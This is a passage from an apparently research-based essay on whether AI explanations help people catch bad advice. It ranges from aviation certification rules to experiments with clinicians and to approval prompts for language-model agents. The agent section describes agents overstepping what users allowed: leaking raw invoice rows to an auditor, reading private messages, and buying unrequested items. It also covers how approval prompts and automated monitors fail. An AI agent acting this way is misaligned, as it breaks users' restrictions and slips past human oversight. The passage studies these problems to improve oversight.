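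A sensible compromise is to let most details vary but fix a minimum that no setting can remove. For the crew, this would be the source and age of the runway report and the spare runway length. EASA's objective EXP-19 could support such a minimum. Under it, operators should learn about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Designers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and the system monitors whether it is still within them. If the designers had set 30 minutes as the maximum age for a runway report, the aid would display a warning with its recommendation of A, even though the crew agreed with the recommendation. This works only for problems the designers foresaw.

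### Which of this is binding

The EXP and HF objectives are not binding in themselves, but EASA can refer to them when it certifies a particular product, so manufacturers have good reason to follow them. Large aeroplanes must already meet a general specification, CS 25.1302, which requires a flight deck that helps crews avoid errors and manage those that occur. EASA considers this specification a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. It found no equivalent requirements for the design of air traffic control equipment.

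The first step towards binding rules came on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications are general, and EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect them to existing aviation rules. The framework would initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be and would bar safety-related systems from learning while in service. In the Halldale article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency in September as still moving towards requirements for particular domains.

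In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, a draft successor to Issue 02, and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stored knowledge) and Level 3 automation. The addition of reinforcement learning matters for any diversion aid that learned by trial and error in simulated flights. A blog post on the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. The post also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces a human overseer at Level 3. Like Issue 02, Proposed Issue 03 is guidance, so it would not be binding even in its final form.

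Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which EASA's advice on trust and detail could make worse. But Article 14 doesn't specify what an explanation should contain or when it should appear, so EASA's objectives are much more useful to a designer.

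The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Under a political agreement to revise the timetable, reported in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 in certain areas, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as industrial machinery.

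In aviation, by contrast, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and regulators must apply the Act consistently with aviation's own safety rules (EASA, 2026). Article 14 therefore applies on the flight deck through rules that EASA is still writing. Until they are finished, what the diversion crew see on their display depends mainly on the manufacturer and on what EASA asks for when it certifies that aid.

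## Whether explanations help operators catch bad decisions

To find out whether explanations help operators catch bad decisions, researchers need to measure what share of the system's correct decisions operators accept and what share of its wrong ones. The first should be close to 100% and the second close to zero.

Suppose operators receive 100 recommendations from an aid, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with them:

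| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Recommendations accepted | 52 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The explanations did not make operators better at telling right advice from wrong. With explanations, operators accepted 80% of right recommendations instead of 60%, and 40% of wrong ones instead of 20%, so the gap between the two rates stayed at 40 percentage points. The manufacturer could still report that explanations increased trust, satisfaction and acceptance. It could even report better decisions, because operators accepted right advice or refused wrong advice in 76 cases out of 100, up from 64. But they did better overall only because they accepted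 more advice from an aid that is usually right. Accepting all of it would have given them 80 correct responses. If the aid were right half the time, they would respond correctly in 70 cases out of 100 with or without explanations.

Experiments in which all the advice is correct, such as Winikoff's, can't measure how often operators catch wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so participants could become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often.

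Operators who accept every correct recommendation and reject every wrong one can still make bad decisions, because after rejecting a recommendation they have to find the right answer themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake reaches 55%. Researchers therefore also compare the final decisions with those the person and the AI would each make alone, and they call it complementary performance when the two together do better than either.

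Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the operator follows whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment, given what they know. This standard is fairer to operators but less useful for judging a display, because a better display might have given the operator the information to spot the error.

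### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Participants in such an experiment can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

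To avoid this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each participant either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and collected data from about 100 in each version of each task. Some participants worked without the AI, some saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

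On the beer reviews, people without the AI were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than either alone, but explanations gave no significant benefit.

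The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an argument for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This matches the invented example, where explanations make people more likely to agree with everything. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in that task without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less.

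When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers also had it argue for its second choice. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they got no extra help with the AI's confident mistakes. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw human-written versions of these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A manufacturer that relied on such ratings would choose the explanations, even though they didn't significantly improve decisions.

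### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they may as well accept the answer or work it out themselves. This may be why earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance.

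A simple version of the idea is that people check when

*k* < *e* × *V*

where *k* is the cost of checking, *e* is the probability that the AI is wrong and *V* is what they gain by correcting an error. An explanation can help by lowering *k*. The formula also implies that people will check less as an AI becomes more reliable. If its error rate falls from 20% to 1%, checking is worth only a twentieth as much, unless the remaining errors are more serious.

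The researchers tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted a path to the exit it picked. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. On the two smaller sizes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest, where finding the exit unaided was hard, the highlighted path led people to accept fewer wrong answers and improved their accuracy.

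The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze one step at a time. Although the directions contained the same information, people accepted more wrong answers with them than with the highlighted path, and the directions were no better than no explanation.

In a third, exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Fifteen people saw this version, each faced three wrong answers, and nobody accepted any of them. But this is a small sample. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, a true error rate of 6% would still produce no errors about 6% of the time.

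Higher bonuses also reduced overreliance. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The highlighted path again helped.

These studies are good evidence that people use explanations to catch errors when checking is easy enough. But mazes suit explanations unusually well. Anyone can recognise a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that crossed one. When a learned system makes a mistake, its explanation may contain no such obvious error.

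### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld conclude more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. If an AI states where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But if it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the label from the highlighted text, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

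Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better together, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. This striking pattern supports Fok and Weld's argument, but it isn't an independent test because they decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

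They also describe two ways an explanation of the AI's reasoning can mislead. The AI may make a bad decision for a believable reason, so the reader sees nothing wrong. Or it may make a good decision for a bad reason, and the reader rejects it. Even a reader who doesn't wrongly reject the decision has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation hasn't saved any work.

An operator can confirm that a stated reason is true without learning whether the decision is right. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which an AI recommends one exit as having the shortest route and shows the path to it. A person can see from the path that this exit is reachable, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if shown the shortest path to every exit. The diversion crew would have the same problem if the aid recommended A and cited only its distance and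 runway length.

Some decisions can't be verified when they are made. No explanation can prove that a borrower will repay a loan, because repayment depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. In such cases, an explanation can at most reveal a mistake in the inputs or the reasoning.

### Clinicians making a diagnosis

The participants in these experiments were ordinary people doing tasks that require no training. Professionals might do better, because they know more about what makes a reason good.

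Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over.

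About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. That difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a moderate benefit remains possible. But even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

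Fok and Weld suggested that doctors should become suspicious if a lung model highlighted something outside the lungs. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which the heatmap marked signs of age, such as bone density, in a patient who didn't have pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A coloured patch over a bone doesn't show that the model has used the patient's age as a shortcut, so a doctor could assume that the diagnosis is sensible and the heatmap is just imprecise.

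Explanations also added little for specialists whose AI wasn't deliberately biased. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias. The study they considered most rigorous compared three kinds of explanation on understanding, trust and satisfaction among people who were not medical experts.

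### Clinicians choosing a treatment

A diagnosis is a classification, usually with a correct answer to compare it with. The diversion crew have to choose an action, which is closer to prescribing a treatment. The best-documented experiments on this kind of decision come from a group at Imperial College London that studies sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive care doctors treat sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody has established the best dose of either for each patient.

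Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the factors that had influenced the AI most. The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour without the explanation and 85 with it. The vasopressor dose moved by the same amount with or without the explanation. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

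This shows that a simple explanation didn't make the recommendations more persuasive, but it can't show whether that was good or bad, because the researchers had no correct dose to compare the prescriptions with. Their next experiment avoided this problem by including doses so extreme that most specialists would consider them dangerous.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, ran their experiment in a simulated hospital ward. Each of 38 doctors examined six patients, represented by a mannequin, a monitor and paper charts, and prescribed doses. A screen then showed an AI's advice with four explanations, including the AI's prediction of how the new doses would affect the risk of death and the three past cases that had influenced it most. The researchers had written all the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two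 of the six patients. The doctors could change their prescriptions, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe advice and 29% of its safe advice. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the AI themselves. Using the 83% figure, the gap between unsafe and safe advice was 54 percentage points, compared with only about 15 in the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

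This is encouraging evidence about professionals, but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped. The doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, which probably made an extreme recommendation easy to recognise. They also had no time limit. In a study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

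Eye-tracking gives some indication of how the doctors caught the errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked. They fixed their gaze on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the group was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The doctors didn't return to the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. They may have caught the errors simply by comparing the recommended dose with their own.

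After one unsafe recommendation, an experimenter playing the nurse tried three times to change each doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, went from stopping the AI to accepting its advice. So a doctor who has already caught a bad recommendation can still accept it if somebody argues for it.

Nagendran and colleagues discuss another study, which is the most direct test of whether explanations help clinicians catch bad treatment advice. Researchers gave clinicians a tool for choosing psychiatric medication and deliberately made some of its recommendations poor. Explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor recommendations. Laypeople have sometimes done better, as when participants used the costs of alternative routes to reject a delivery robot's plan. But those participants could check the plan against the listed costs, and doctors have nothing equivalent for most prescriptions.

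### Results from hundreds of experiments

Individual experiments use different people, tasks and explanations, so a failure in one may not carry over to another. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

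The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were more accurate, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

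AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, but the same pattern continues. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which concerned a different comparison. It also doesn't show that people caught more errors. When the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation that makes people accept everything the AI suggests will also bring them closer to the AI's accuracy, as in the invented example. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed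 from the others in other ways.

Explanations may help more when people are also told the correct answer after each case, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). The paper re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 review, only ten of which included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

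People plausibly need feedback to learn which reasons go with mistakes, but no experiment in the review compared the same task with and without it, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback after every question and still did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. If the effect is real, it mainly supports training operators with feedback. Crews rarely divert and may never learn whether the other airport would have been better, but a simulator can show them hundreds of recommendations and the right answer after each one.

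These averages also count every mistake equally. An operator who replaces ten of the system's decisions with slightly worse ones but prevents one crash lowers the average accuracy, yet is still worth having. Few experiments include errors that differ this much in severity, so the meta-analyses are hard to apply to aviation or intensive care.

### Showing confidence or reliability instead

A system can also show how likely it is to be right, without giving reasons. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI made seven mistakes on the 25 reviews where it was least confident and one on the other 25. Someone who checked only the first group would have found seven of the eight mistakes by looking at half the reviews.

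Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. About 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. The language model in that experiment didn't meet this standard at first, so the researchers had to adjust its confidence figures using a separate set of reviews.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of support for high-stakes decisions. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the quality of its advice, whereas written explanations brought only a small, non-significant improvement. In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, experiments that displayed confidence did no better on average than those that didn't. Confidence is quicker to read than an explanation and often just as good, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is reliably better.

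A model's confidence usually depends on its inputs being correct. If the diversion crew's aid had only the old runway report, it could be 98% confident in A. That confidence would be justified if the runway were still dry, but since it isn't, showing the crew the figure would make the mistake more convincing.

A reliability figure for the type of case is more useful than a general one, which is the same for every recommendation. Suppose the aid is right 97% of the time with a runway report less than 30 minutes old and 75% of the time with an older one. Showing "75%" beside a recommendation based on an older report would give the crew a reason to call the tower, even if the display didn't explain the recommendation.

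### When an explanation is likely to help

Three conditions account for most of these results. The operator must know something that didn't come from the system, be able to check the system's reason in the time available, and be able to see a difference in the explanation when the system is wrong.

| Explanation | Independent knowledge | Quick to check | Visible sign of an error | Effect on catching errors |
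|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path, large maze | The walls | Yes | The path crosses a wall | Improved |
| Written directions, same maze | The walls | No | Only after tracing each step | None |
| Highlighted words in a beer review | The rest of the review | No quicker than reading it all | Often none | Slightly worse |
| Heatmap from a biased X-ray model | Medical training and the patient's history | Probably | Marks outside the lungs, hard to interpret | No significant improvement |
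| Costs of a robot's alternative routes | A list of prices | Yes | Another route costs less | Improved |

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested the first condition by giving people knowledge of the situation instead of an explanation. Participants without specialist training acted as commanders of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to approve or abort a landing. Some first saw background information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. Everyone then studied charts of the proposed landing and made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. In one version of the experiment, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants didn't know about. Those who had seen the background information made better decisions and were better at working out when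 the AI failed.

Operators' independent knowledge has to be correct, or at least open to correction. The diversion crew are wrong about A's runway, but they can check the aid's sentence about the rain with the tower. The sentence reads the same whether the rain is real or a sensor is faulty, and it is useful in both cases because the crew can check it. Without a radio, it wouldn't help them tell whether the rain was real.

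When the crew and the aid both choose A from the old report, the crew think an error is very unlikely. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, even an easy check then won't seem worth doing, so a warning about the report's age would have to be hard to miss, like the path that turned blue in the maze.

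## Approving the actions of AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email, until it finishes a task. Before an action with outside consequences, many agents pause and show an approval prompt, which describes the action for an operator to allow or refuse. Unlike the diversion crew, who judge a single recommendation, this operator judges one step in a long series. Whether that step is acceptable may depend on something that happened many steps earlier.

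*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

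The tasks that agents can complete are getting longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time *t* that people needed. Such a curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)))

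The time horizon is e^(*a*/*b*), the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, most of them in software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

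Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than these tests, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks there. Even so, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can carry out hundreds of file operations and commands for one request. An operator approving a late step will rarely remember those approved much earlier.

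### Arranging the facts around the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one version and judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning they would break the user's original restriction.

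The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. Another version added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log version also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order.

The last version presented the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. A statement just above the buttons connected the earlier steps to the next one. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and the action would send it to the auditor. The display highlighted the log entries that supported this statement, and the operator could open them. The display did not label the request a violation, so operators still had to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves.

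| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33.2 s |

The gap between the approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests widened with each version, so people became better at telling the two apart. They also became slightly more reluctant to approve anything, but this accounts for only a small part of the change.

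Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the evidence that the consequence display's arrangement of them also helped is weaker. After adjustment for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true difference could be zero. With only 20 people using each version, the experiment was too small to establish whether a difference of this size was real. The consequence display saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, but participants found both much more demanding than the plain prompt.

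The consequence display made no difference in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that has passed through several others, and that operators may need to see the chain step by step.

The statements in this experiment were also always correct. If the recording software had missed the step where the agent copied the invoice rows, the display would have made the file look harmless, and an operator would have had less reason to open the log. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements.

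Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, operators using the consequence display would stop about three more unsafe actions than those using the plain prompt, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. That would be worthwhile if the unsafe actions leaked customer records, but not if they misfiled a receipt. The approval rates would probably change too, because people who see mostly harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

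### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished work. Their agent carried out tasks in a web browser and displayed its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The initial study showed how easily people miss a small error in a long display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

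The researchers then tried three shorter displays, each on different tasks. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, the second gave the answer with links to the evidence, and the third listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family didn't want guest passes. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the links and 65% with the list. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan but carry out a step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than how well each step was done.

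For the final study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Every participant used both this display and the original.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

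The gain in accuracy was too small and uncertain to be meaningful (*g* = 0.18, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). The time saving was larger (*g* = −0.65), but its interval also included zero. The clearest change was that people who had missed an error became more confident that there wasn't one (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

Part of the reason may be that the display showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. Hossain and colleagues instead based their display's statements on a record of the agent's actions, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with that display than with the log. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the source of the information caused the different results, but a tick based only on the agent's claim is not further evidence that the claim is true.

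### Rules written in advance

Operators could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day that included emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond it and included buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

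One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model had flagged. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
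| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Their adjusted rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of people with a screening model, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

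The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left those decisions to prompts during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 themselves and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, a rule that would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

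It is less clear why this group then approved so much. Its members received prompts only for actions under an "ask" rule, so the approval rate leaves out actions they had already forbidden. Even if those are counted as refusals, 60% of all the overreach still went ahead. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment didn't test this. Their earlier intentions also predicted their approvals poorly. During the day, participants were prompted about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said an agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

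Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, whether or not the participant wanted it, so approving one wasn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who hadn't thought of travel insurance might be glad of the offer. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but people with rules also approved the more intrusive actions more often. They let the agent read private messages in 17 of 23 prompts, compared with 12 of 34 among people who were asked to approve every action.

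In the group with the screening model, people approved almost half of the seven overreach actions even though the model had flagged all of them. A good filter brings the right requests to the operator's attention, but the prompt also has to include a reason to refuse.

### What repeated prompts do to attention

Programmers who work with agents may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, compared with 18 actions in the simulated day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

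Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove inattention. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read. Many avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

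Anthropic also reports an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

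The cost-benefit account of checking predicts this decline, because every harmless prompt makes the next one seem less worth reading. The size of the decline is less certain, because the testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster workers to begin with. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, if testers who expected an evaluation missed more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands, a prompt that shows only the next command is a weak safeguard.

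Developers also report approving agents' requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, just under half thought they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking every request defeats the purpose of working faster. Another, with a deadline three hours away, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

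People check requests more carefully when they look risky. In the survey, 77% did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests. These priorities are sensible, but someone following them would still miss the invoice file. Sending a report to an approved auditor is neither destructive nor surprising, so the request looks normal, as airport A did to the crew.

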